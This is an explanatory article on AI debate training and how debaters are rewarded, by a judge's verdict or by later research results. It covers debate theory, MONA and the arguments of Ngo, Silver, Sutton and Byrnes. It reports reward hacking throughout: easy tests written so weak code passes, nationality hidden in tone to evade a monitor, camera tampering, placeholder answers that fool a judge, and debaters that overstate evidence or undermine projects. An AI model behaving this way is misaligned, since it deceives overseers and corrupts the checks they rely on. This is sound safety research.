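# Training AI debaters on immediate judge verdicts versus eventual research outcomes

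## Debates about research decisions and the two ways to reward them

Debate trains AI systems by having them argue against each other. One system proposes an answer or a plan, another attacks it, and a judge (a person or, more often, a weaker AI model) reads the exchange and decides who won. The winner gets a higher reward, and training makes its way of arguing more likely next time. Debate is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on work the supervisor could not do, or easily check, alone.

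Debate could help laboratories choose between research projects, since AI systems can now write far more proposals than any laboratory could afford to carry out. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a laboratory should fund a proposal. The developer can reward them based on the judge's decision, which arrives within minutes, or on how the research turns out, which takes months or years to learn. The two rewards may train quite different debaters.

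### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI. In their version, two agents see the same question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then reads the transcript and picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one agent's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

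Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge knows none of this beforehand and has to follow only the line of argument that both debaters think will decide the question. The whole approach depends on their claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and a judge can supervise debaters who know much more than the judge does.

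"AI safety via debate" supports training by debate with an analogy from complexity theory. Without a debate, a judge limited to quick checks can verify solutions to problems in the class NP, such as a filled-in sudoku. Perfectly played debates in front of the same judge would settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe is much larger and that includes working out who wins a long board game. The paper acknowledges that whether real judges and models behave anything like this is an empirical question.

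Recent experiments often use an asymmetric form of debate with a proposer and a critic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models to play both roles on competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or training on another model's judgments.) The proposer writes a solution, the critic argues that it is wrong, and a smaller Gemini model, which stays fixed during training, votes eight times on whether to accept it. The proposer's reward $r$ is the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is $1-r$. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

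The critic is used only in training. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that at deployment they keep only the proposer's first answer. If the same method were applied to research funding, the trained model would make good recommendations without any debate.

### How a reward changes a debater

Most of this training uses a policy gradient. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, each output gets a reward, and the training rule makes an output more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a baseline. Outputs that fall below the baseline become less likely. For a single output the update is

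$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\bigl(R(x,y)-b(x)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt (the proposal plus the debate so far), $y$ is the text the debater wrote, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes that text. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ points in the direction that raises this probability fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. $R$ is the reward and $b$ is the baseline. If a critic's attacks on one proposal earn 0.5 on average and the baseline is set to that average, an attack that earns 0.75 gets a multiplier of +0.25 and becomes more likely, while one that earns 0.25 gets −0.25 and becomes less likely. The raw estimate of the gradient is very noisy, and *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the output reduces the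 noise without biasing the estimate.

The reward enters this formula only as a number, so a critic who found a real flaw and a critic who browbeat the judge get the same multiplier if they won the same share of votes. This allows reward hacking, where a model gets a high reward by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing what the developer intended.

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in training a model to generate research ideas. A judge model compared each idea with the abstract of a real accepted paper and rewarded a match. The generator learned to submit a placeholder, roughly the words "the answer part", instead of an idea. The judge then generated the missing idea itself, found that it matched the abstract very well, and gave full marks.

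Rewards must also arrive quickly for the update to work well. Policy-gradient algorithms, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes them, learn from text the model has generated recently instead of from a stored archive. After enough updates the model argues differently, so a reward for an old argument is a poor guide to improving new ones. A slow judge therefore slows training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider it hopeless to get fast human judgments on tasks where a single attempt can run to millions of tokens (word fragments), which is one reason they use a model as judge. Irving and colleagues expected a similar problem in 2018 and suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most debates.

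The need for fresh samples is a practical constraint, and it may not be strict. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) interprets one popular family of updates mathematically without assuming fresh samples. Learning from late rewards would require something similar, because the samples are no longer fresh when the rewards arrive.

### When the question is what to fund

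Kenton and colleagues had an answer key for every verdict, which they kept out of debate training and used to measure whether the judge was still right, but funding decisions have no such key. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, from fuzzy tasks, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. The worst fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgment is systematically flawed, and the paper includes dividing resources between research directions among them. Its historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed light waves travelled. A funding judge in 1880 would very likely have endorsed aether research, and a debater trained on that judge's verdicts would have learned to recommend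 it.

Even experts often disagree about which research proposal is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had ten AI safety researchers score 135 proposals written by an AI model. At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time, about what chance would give. Agreement rose to 68% after pairs of researchers discussed their differences and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments given with strong confidence. These figures measure agreement about which proposal looks better on paper, not which would have worked.

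Debate is also harder to apply to research decisions because they depend partly on facts that nobody can produce yet. In the holiday debate, the deciding facts already exist, and a debater can produce them. Irving and colleagues observed that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin, and a research proposal presents partly the same problem. Debaters can show that the budget is too small, or that somebody already tried the method and it failed, but they cannot produce the result of an experiment that nobody has run. They have to argue about probabilities using many pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues noted in their 2018 paper that such arguments are awkward for debate, because its rules let a critic win by refuting a single point.

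### Verdict reward and outcome reward

The *verdict* is the judge's decision, given before anyone knows how the research turns out. The *outcome* is what people observe after the research is done, such as a measured result, a replication, or a citation count. A *verdict reward* is a training reward that the developer computes from the verdict, and an *outcome reward* is one computed from the outcome. Under both, the proposer can get $r$ and the critic $1-r$, and only the source of $r$ differs.

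Outcomes are easiest to obtain in AI research, where an experiment can be a short training run. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs it and returns a score. On one of their two tasks, speeding up the training of a small language model, each idea got 25 minutes on eight GPUs (the processors used for AI training), or about 3.3 GPU-hours per reward. One training step tested 128 ideas in parallel on 1,024 GPUs. Larger experiments use more compute. The experimental records behind *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), about 2,600 in total, represent more than 171,000 GPU-hours, or about 66 each.

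| | Verdict reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Seconds with a model as judge, minutes or hours with a person | 25 minutes in Si and colleagues' experiments; months or years for most research |
| Cost of one reward | A few calls to a model, or some of an expert's time | The cost of doing the research |
| Number available | One or more for every debate | At most one for every project somebody carries out; none for rejected proposals |
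| Who can influence it | The debaters, through what they write | The people or systems doing the research, whoever chose the measure, and luck |

The last row needs qualification, because measured results can be hacked too. While Si and colleagues were developing their system, the generated ideas repeatedly altered the language model to let it see the words it was supposed to predict, which made its score meaningless. They had to rewrite the evaluation to stop this.

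Some outcome rewards still rely on a judge. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes training agents to reproduce published findings. A judge model scores each attempt on five criteria, since a figure that matches the original does not prove that the experiment was sound. The two rewards differ in when the evaluation happens, so an evaluator scoring an outcome has seen the research, while a judge giving an immediate verdict has seen only arguments about it.

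### A running example

The following comparison uses invented numbers. A laboratory receives a stream of research proposals, and a proposer and a critic debate each one before a judge.

- Half of all proposals are good and half are weak.
- Good proposals succeed 20% of the time and weak ones 10%.
- The laboratory learns whether a project succeeded 18 months after the decision.
- The judge endorses 70% of the good proposals and 30% of the weak ones.

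A "good" proposal here has a 20% chance of success, twice the 10% chance of the others. Four out of five good proposals still fail, so one project's result is weak evidence about whether funding it was wise. Both percentages are illustrative and don't come from a study. They reflect the assumption that most research fails, even when the decision to try it was right.

Some evidence supports the judge's 70% accuracy. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained small models on past benchmark results to predict which of two ideas had scored higher. Their most accurate model was right 77% of the time, and one that also explained its reasoning was right 71% of the time. For AI safety proposals, 70% looks high. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched expert preferences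 on 60% of their final set of pairs, while other experts would match them on an estimated 77%. Both studies tested choices between two options, which is a somewhat different task from endorsing or rejecting a single proposal. The 70% also describes the judge before training, and training pushes the debaters to find whatever the judge gets wrong.

The 18-month wait for outcomes is the biggest problem for ordinary training. Si and colleagues ran 68 rounds of updates on their language-model task, at 25 minutes a round, for a total of a little over a day of experiments. With an 18-month wait after each round, the same 68 rounds would take 102 years. Any workable scheme has to collect many outcomes in parallel and learn from old decisions.

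### Three views, and what people have tried

A developer could reward debaters for winning the judge's verdict, reasoning that verdicts are plentiful and that a good opponent will expose most attempts to mislead the judge. The developer could instead wait for research outcomes, because persuasive arguments cannot change the result of an experiment. A third option is to combine the two, for instance by training the judge on the results of past research and then using its quick verdicts, or by using a small number of measured outcomes to correct a large number of verdicts. The disagreement is about whether a judge's errors under pressure from debaters do more harm than the scarcity and noise of real results.

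As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained debaters on how research eventually turned out. Debate training has relied on immediate rewards. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) rewarded debaters according to the judge's confidence in their side, on questions about short stories. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) prepares models for debate with a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for an incorrect one, which requires an answer key. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate as a source of reward labels for code and logic puzzles, and cautioned that the results might not carry over to fuzzier work.

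Some experiments on using AI for research come close to training debaters on research outcomes, but each leaves something out. Si and colleagues trained an idea generator on measured results, but without debate. Its average score rose while its best score did not, and by the end 119 of the 128 ideas in a batch were versions of the same two. Mule and colleagues' models learned from real results but never faced a debater trying to persuade them. Salimi and colleagues had a panel of models argue over research ideas, but the panel rewarded resemblance to accepted papers, regardless of how those papers later fared, and its members were never trained to argue.

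The evidence on how to reward research debaters is therefore indirect. It comes from debate training on mathematics and reading questions, studies of how well people and models forecast research results, and theory on learning from delayed and noisy rewards. There is no public evidence from industry so far, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

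## The case for rewarding the immediate verdict

Speed and cost aside, some AI safety researchers prefer verdict rewards because they give an AI system no incentive to look for plans that work for reasons nobody understands. The system gets reward only for plans that an overseer finds good beforehand. An outcome reward does give the system an incentive to look for plans nobody understands, because a good result earns the same reward however the system got it. The support for this view consists of conceptual arguments, a short theorem and some small reinforcement learning experiments that did not involve debate.

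### Approval-directed agents and process supervision

Paul Christiano, who later helped to propose debate, described *approval-directed agents* in 2014. In his example, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly his human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Arthur plays chess, he makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when he could find better ones, so he can play no better than the weaker of Arthur and Hugh.

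Christiano accepted this limit because he expected errors to do less harm. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur works half-heartedly, and Hugh soon notices. An agent pursuing a badly specified goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the problem. But Christiano also saw that Hugh might give high ratings to actions he doesn't understand, and that an agent maximising his ratings might find those actions.

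Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) applies similar reasoning to long projects. Ought, a research organisation that was working on AI for literature review, distinguished between outcome-based systems, which learn end to end from their final results, and process-based systems, which break a task into steps that people understand and get direct supervision on their reasoning. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope for process-based reasons. They had never watched an identical telescope unfold in space, but they understood its modules and deployment plan.

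Ought gave two reasons to supervise the process. Many important tasks, including decades-long forecasts and AI alignment research, have no usable outcome data. And where outcome data exists, a capable enough system will eventually learn to game the measure. One of Ought's examples is an AI that advises a business on hiring and product launches. A developer could train it on later returns, to make decisions that look good in hindsight, or on what a human supervisor using AI tools thinks is a good decision at the time. Ought conceded that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric, and that it had replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing.

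A debate verdict fits this definition only partly. It is a single score at the end of a contest and doesn't check each step of the debaters' reasoning, but it doesn't depend on results in the world. Ought listed persuading people in short conversations among the tasks where training data is plentiful and AI will easily surpass people. Debating in front of a judge is such a conversation, so rewarding verdicts could train persuasion, the skill Ought worried about, when the developer hopes to train research judgment.

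### MONA's objective

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned the approval idea into a training method called *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, where an agent gets a high reward through several steps that are each insufficient alone, such as weakening a test and then passing it.

Suppose an agent takes a series of actions that ends at step $T$. At step $i$ it is in state $s_i$, takes action $a_i$ and gets reward $r(s_i,a_i)$. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to choose the action that maximises

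$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Bigr]$$

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the expected total of all later rewards. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Weakening the test at step 1 may earn nothing immediately, but it makes the reward at step 2 easier to get. Because the second term credits step 1 with that gain, weakening the test is worthwhile.

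MONA drops the second term, so the agent maximises only $r(s_i,a_i)$, which is the same as setting $\gamma=0$. This removes the incentive to prepare a hack for later, along with the incentive to prepare anything else. A researcher trained this way would never build an instrument, because the reward comes only once somebody uses it.

Farquhar and colleagues restore the missing foresight with an approval term:

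$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent therefore earns reward for building the instrument if the overseer can see what it is for. Farquhar and colleagues allow the overseer to use prediction markets, tournaments and even entire research projects to make the estimate, and the agent may explain why its action is a good idea. But the overseer must not look at what the action led to.

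The judge's verdict in a debate could supply this approval. A reader commenting on a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also called *MONA*, sketched such an arrangement, with one model arguing for an action, another arguing against it, and a third judging. The reader worried that the agent would learn to produce actions that look good to the judge but achieve little. Another reader replied that it is surely easier to fool a person about the result of a task lasting weeks than about a single step.

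### What the theorem covers

Farquhar and colleagues prove what MONA changes by using a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from each action to the things it affects. An agent has a *control incentive* on something if the agent could get more reward by controlling that thing directly. In the graph, the agent has this incentive when a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to a reward used to train that decision.

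Under ordinary training, action $a_i$ produces state $s_i$, which affects the next state, and so on to $s_T$. Each state affects a reward, and all of these rewards count, so the agent has a control incentive on every state from $s_i$ to $s_T$ and every reward from $r_i$ to $r_T$. Under MONA, only $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$ count, and the action affects them only through $s_i$. The agent therefore has a control incentive on $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, but not on any of the later states $s_{i+1},\ldots,s_T$ or rewards $r_{i+1},\ldots,r_T$.

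The proof is only a few lines long, and the result depends on the diagram being right, in particular on there being no arrow from later states back to the approval. If the overseer waits to see the consequences, the diagram needs that arrow, and Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step hacking can then come back. Even when the theorem holds, the agent still has an incentive to control the approval itself.

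This result is about incentives, so it doesn't guarantee how a trained model will behave. A model might still pursue goals over many steps if it picked them up elsewhere in training. It might also reach a multi-step hack by accident, if every step towards it happens to look good to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that an agent which perfectly maximises MONA's objective does at least as well as an expert, provided the approval equals the total future reward that the expert would expect to collect after the agent's action. Intuitively, the agent picks the best next move on the assumption that the expert will take over afterwards. If the expert is optimal, so is the agent. The condition on approval is demanding for a research judge, who would need to know how much each proposal is worth to somebody who would carry it out well.

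### Experiments with code, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments they had designed so that reward hacking could occur and be measured. Two of them used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. In these two, MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards training the first.

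In the coding environment, the model wrote tests for a Python problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. Across ten runs with different random seeds, ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but far too easy, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. This model got a higher measured reward than the one trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on good tests that Farquhar and colleagues had kept out of training. Its tests already looked narrower than the MONA model's after 300 to 400 training steps, before the hacking was clear from the reward curves.

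Gemini was already good at such problems, so for this experiment Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this subtly affected what the model explored and learned.

In the loan environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues generated the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The model was supposed to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned it. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score from cash flow alone was $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

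Over five seeds, MONA reached roughly that score. Ordinary training exceeded it and hardly ever triggered the monitor, because the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. To confirm this, Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality on otherwise identical applications. The ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while MONA's did not change.

A mistake in one run suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide what it was doing. Farquhar and colleagues had reversed the sign of the penalty, so they were rewarding the model for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out and used tone instead. The researchers suspect that it was reluctant to mention nationality even before this training.

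The third environment is a small gridworld, where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can interfere with the camera and collect the reward twice. Farquhar and colleagues mostly solved this environment by exact calculation, and they also ran ten trials per method with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from the PPO data they released:

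| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% |

The overseer had an unusual advantage, because Farquhar and colleagues computed its approval from a policy that already did the task perfectly. The approval therefore reflected the true value of every move. A judge of research proposals has no comparable advantage. When they added noise to the approval, the one-step agent behaved as intended less consistently. An agent with no approval at all needed a longer horizon to do the task, though it avoided hacking better than one with very noisy approval. So in this gridworld, safety came mainly from the short horizon, and the approval made the agent competent.

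Heath also replaced the perfect approval with a learned model of it, which is closer to what a laboratory would have. The best run showed no reward hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The absence of hacking is weak evidence because an agent that can't yet do the task has little chance to hack it.

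### Misleading the judge and steering the project

Most debate training already resembles MONA, because nothing that happens after the verdict changes the reward. The debaters still plan ahead within the debate, since the final verdict rewards their earlier turns too. In MONA's argument, the whole debate counts as one step, and the research project comes after that step.

The invented numbers below compare three versions of a good proposal from the running example. The plain version uses an independent test of success. The lenient version lets the project team choose its own measure after seeing the results, which raises the chance of a recorded success from 20% to 50% without improving the research. The overstated version uses the independent test but exaggerates the early evidence, which raises the judge's endorsement rate from 70% to 85%. Neither the critic nor the judge notices either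 trick.

Suppose the proposer writes each version equally often, the laboratory carries out all three, and the baseline is the average reward. That average is 0.75 for verdicts and 0.30 for outcomes. The multipliers show how strongly training pushes the proposer towards each version:

| Version | Judge endorses | Multiplier from verdicts | Recorded success | Multiplier from outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
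| Plain | 70% | −0.05 | 20% | −0.10 |
| Lenient measure | 70% | −0.05 | 50% | +0.20 |
| Overstated evidence | 85% | +0.10 | 20% | −0.10 |

The outcome reward trains the proposer to choose lenient measures, but the verdict reward doesn't, even though the judge doesn't know the measure is lenient. A trick the judge misses raises the verdict reward only if it makes the proposal look better, so the developer doesn't have to anticipate every way of rigging a result. However, the verdict reward trains the proposer to overstate its evidence, which the outcome reward doesn't do.

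An outcome reward gives the critic a different incentive, which is to make the project fail. The critic receives $1-r$, so it gains when the project fails, and its objections can help cause that failure. For example, if it persuades the laboratory to halve the sample size, the experiment becomes less likely to find anything. Under a verdict reward, the critic's reward doesn't depend on what happens to the project after the verdict.

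These advantages depend on what the developer asks the judge. If the question is "will the laboratory record a success?", a perceptive judge should prefer the lenient version, because it will record more successes. The verdict reward then encourages the same trick as the outcome reward. Farquhar and colleagues warn that in their loan environment, an overseer who used a prediction market for its approval could reward a hack without knowing it existed, because traders might notice the hidden signal of nationality and correctly bet on a high score. It is safer to ask the judge whether the research is worth doing and whether its test is fair.

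A debater can still mislead the judge under any version of the question. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent still benefits from making its plan look as good as possible at the moment of approval. They argue that this single-step reward hacking is less dangerous because a single action gives the agent fewer ways to undermine its evaluation, and the developer can keep each step small enough to limit the damage. They also expect single-step hacks to produce mostly useless behaviour. MONA's experiments don't test how often trained debaters exploit their judges.

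The argument from small steps is weaker for research funding. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and an 18-month project is a very large step. A laboratory could shorten the step by holding a new debate every three months. The judge in each debate could see all results so far, because they are part of the current state. To keep MONA's protection, the developer would only have to keep those results out of the rewards for earlier debates.

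### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued against one-step training in 2020. He thought it made supervision much harder and that nobody had shown it had a clear safety benefit.

Ngo's practical objection is that an overseer who approves actions beforehand must predict how they will turn out. With outcome rewards, the overseer only has to recognise a good result, and the training algorithm identifies which actions led to it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned from wins and losses, and Ngo estimated that it would have arrived years or decades later if its developers had first needed to understand the advantages of each move. Research proposals are also easier to judge after somebody has tried them, as Ngo pointed out about startup ideas.

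He also questioned whether one-step training is different in principle. Let $M(s,a)$ be the overseer's approval for action $a$ in state $s$. Ngo defined an ordinary reward for moving from $s$ to the next state $s'$:

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

To maximise the long-run total of $R$, an agent values each action at its immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the best action in the next state. Substituting $M$ for the value of that next action cancels the second term and leaves $M(s,a)$. So the far-sighted agent and the one-step agent prefer the same actions. Ngo concluded that an agent could plan for the long term just as dangerously under either kind of training, if planning helps it work out which actions will win approval.

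The equation is correct, but its reward already comes from the overseer's approval, whereas laboratories build outcome rewards by counting successes, citations or benchmark points. Rohin Shah, who later became MONA's senior author, agreed with Ngo that one-step training need not produce short-sighted thinking. But he defended the training because a small error in an ordinary reward can make a catastrophic strategy optimal, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. In the funding example, a slightly lenient measure is a small error in the reward, and it creates a reason to prefer every project that can exploit it.

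Ngo's third objection concerns manipulation. He imagined an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict how the novel will continue. A sufficiently detailed prediction will include the propaganda, which may persuade the overseer. A vague prediction avoids that risk, but then the overseer can't reward plans whose value depends on the details. Ngo expected that limitation to rule out useful work such as engineering, where someone has to order the right bolts months before they are needed.

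The coding experiment is some evidence against this last point. The approval for tests was crude and ignored coverage, yet the model learned to write useful tests and better programs. But that task had only two steps, and the underlying model could already do it well. A research programme depends on many more details that the judge can't foresee.

Ngo also objected that an agent would be unlikely to stumble on a way to tamper with its own training code, so an agent that did tamper would already have intended to. This may be right about the code, but manipulating a measure can be much easier. Agents given ordinary training learned to do it in all three of MONA's environments, although Farquhar and colleagues had built those environments to make it possible.

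His objections were mainly about agents that act in the world. He said they apply less to systems that only propose high-level ideas, such as scientific theories. A research debater falls between these cases, because it only writes text but a laboratory may spend 18 months acting on it.

### The cost of losing surprising strategies

Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary training, and they illustrate the loss with AlphaGo's move 37. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, the program made a move that looked like a blunder to experts, who recognised it as brilliant after the game. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because no human overseer would have approved it beforehand. They developed the method for future systems whose strategies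 people may be unable to check, and they don't recommend it for current systems, whose reward hacking developers can mostly still detect and fix.

Go has a perfect measure of success, so a strange move that wins must have been good enough. Research measures are imperfect, so when a strange proposal gets an excellent result, the laboratory often can't tell from the result alone whether it has found something important or a flaw in its measure.

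Debaters can also explain themselves, which AlphaGo couldn't. A verdict reward encourages a proposer with an unusual idea to find an argument the judge can follow, so the judge will accept some good ideas that look wrong at first. The judge will still reject others because the best evidence for them is an experiment nobody has run. In the running example, the judge rejects 15 of every 50 good proposals. If better arguments can't change the judge's mind about them, a verdict reward trains the proposer to stop suggesting them, and the laboratory never learns that they would have worked. Ngo expected debates about which action to take to benefit greatly from letting the judge refer to later outcomes.

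## The case for rewarding what eventually happened

MONA's developers accept that their method loses some good strategies because nobody would approve them beforehand. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, think this loss is too great. They want AI systems to learn from the consequences of their actions, because a system that learns from judges can't learn anything its judges don't appreciate.

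Researchers at Princeton University also argue for waiting, but because an AI's words can distort a judge's prediction of what will happen. A judge who has seen the outcome doesn't need to predict it. Neither they nor Silver and Sutton trained debaters. The Princeton evidence comes from chatbots that advise customers, and Silver and Sutton's comes mostly from games and formal mathematics.

### A ceiling on what judges can teach

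Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, call the usual source of rewards *human prejudgement*, meaning that an expert judges the AI's proposal before anyone has seen its results. One of their examples is an expert assessing an experiment that an AI scientist has suggested, which is very close to a verdict on a research proposal. They argue that such rewards usually put an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the AI can't discover a better strategy that its rater underrates.

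Suppose, using invented numbers, that the proposer writes familiar and unfamiliar proposals equally often. Familiar ones succeed 20% of the time, and the judge endorses 70% of them. Unfamiliar ones succeed 40% of the time, but the judge endorses only 30% of them. The average verdict reward is 0.5, so familiar proposals get a multiplier of +0.2 and unfamiliar ones get −0.2. If the laboratory carries out both kinds and rewards success instead, the average is 0.3 and the multipliers become −0.1 and +0.1. The verdict reward therefore trains the proposer to stop writing unfamiliar proposals, even though they succeed twice as often. More training makes this worse, because no verdict reveals the mistake. Good arguments could persuade the judge to endorse more unfamiliar proposals, but not those whose best evidence would come from an experiment nobody has run.

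Silver and Sutton would use *grounded rewards*, which come from the environment after the AI has acted. A language tutor could get its reward from exam results, and an AI looking for stronger materials could get it from measurements of tensile strength. People can supply grounded rewards too, if they have experienced the consequences. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, while an expert who reads the recipe is prejudging it. By this definition, a scientist's rating of a study is grounded only if it is based on the finished study rather than the proposal.

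"Welcome to the Era of Experience" also argues from history. An AI trained on expert answers 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments and changing their minds. The paper calls an AI that never does this an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". A debater trained on judges' verdicts in 1880 would have this problem if it learned to recommend aether research.

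Their examples of success are less like research funding. DeepMind's AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, found new strategies in chess and Go. In both cases the reward came quickly and was exactly right. Sutton himself distinguishes mathematics from the physical world, where an AI has to learn consequences by observation. So these systems show that AI can surpass its human examples when outcomes are reliable and easy to obtain, but not that it can do so when outcomes take 18 months to arrive.

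Silver and Sutton have since founded separate companies to pursue this approach. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that Silver's start-up is valued at $5 billion and plans to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab, which works on agents that never stop learning.

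### Learning before the final result

Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), asked how an AI could learn from a goal like building a start-up, which might pay off once in ten years. Sutton's answer was temporal difference learning, a method he helped to invent. The AI learns a *value function* $V(s)$, which predicts the long-term outcome from the current situation $s$. After each step, training uses the change in that prediction:

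$$\delta = r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

Here $r$ is any reward that arrived during the step, $s'$ is the new situation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In Sutton's example, a chess player who captures a piece becomes more confident of winning, and that increase in confidence immediately reinforces the move.

A laboratory could do something similar. Suppose its value function gives a new project a 15% chance of success, and a good pilot result after three months raises this to 30%. With no reward yet and $\gamma$ close to 1, $\delta$ is about +0.15, so training can reinforce the funding decision 15 months before the final outcome. If the pilot goes badly and the prediction falls to 5%, $\delta$ is about −0.10.

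A good value function is hard to get. A chess program can learn which positions lead to wins by playing millions of complete games, but a laboratory needs many finished projects to learn which pilot results lead to success. Until it has them, the value function is another judge making predictions, and debaters can try to influence it if it reads the debate. A prediction that changes because of a measured pilot result is harder to influence with arguments.

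Silver and Sutton acknowledge that some waiting is unavoidable, since new drugs, for example, need real-world trials. They suggest that such delays could naturally slow AI self-improvement.

### Objections to learning from consequences

Silver and Sutton accept that a single measure is a poor goal for a general-purpose AI. They suggest a reward with two levels. At the lower level, the AI maximises a combination of measured signals. At the upper level, feedback from users changes which signals count and by how much. A laboratory might start by rewarding replications and citations equally, notice that its debaters favour fashionable topics, and then give citations less weight.

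The main published objection is Steven Byrnes's *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, agrees that learning from experience will probably produce the most powerful AI, but he thinks such an AI would game whatever it was rewarded for. A fitness assistant rewarded by a step counter could attach the counter to a paint shaker. If users' satisfaction were part of the reward, it could pressure them into saying they are satisfied.

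Byrnes doesn't think the upper level helps, because if every available combination of measures leads to dangerous behaviour, any choice among them will too. He expects developers to fix such problems by trial and error for some time, until an AI can anticipate the fixes and plan around them. He also points out that Silver and Sutton welcome effective strategies that people don't understand, while MONA's developers, who were Silver's colleagues at DeepMind, consider them dangerous. Byrnes finds MONA too limiting but has no safe alternative.

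His most alarming examples involve an AI that acts freely in the world. A debater that only writes text has fewer options, although it could propose a lenient measure of success, which is a small version of the paint shaker example. The two-level scheme is weaker for research because a laboratory would not learn that its weights were wrong until at least 18 months after they had led to bad decisions. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a reply on a personal blog, adds that misleading feedback can make an adjustable reward worse.

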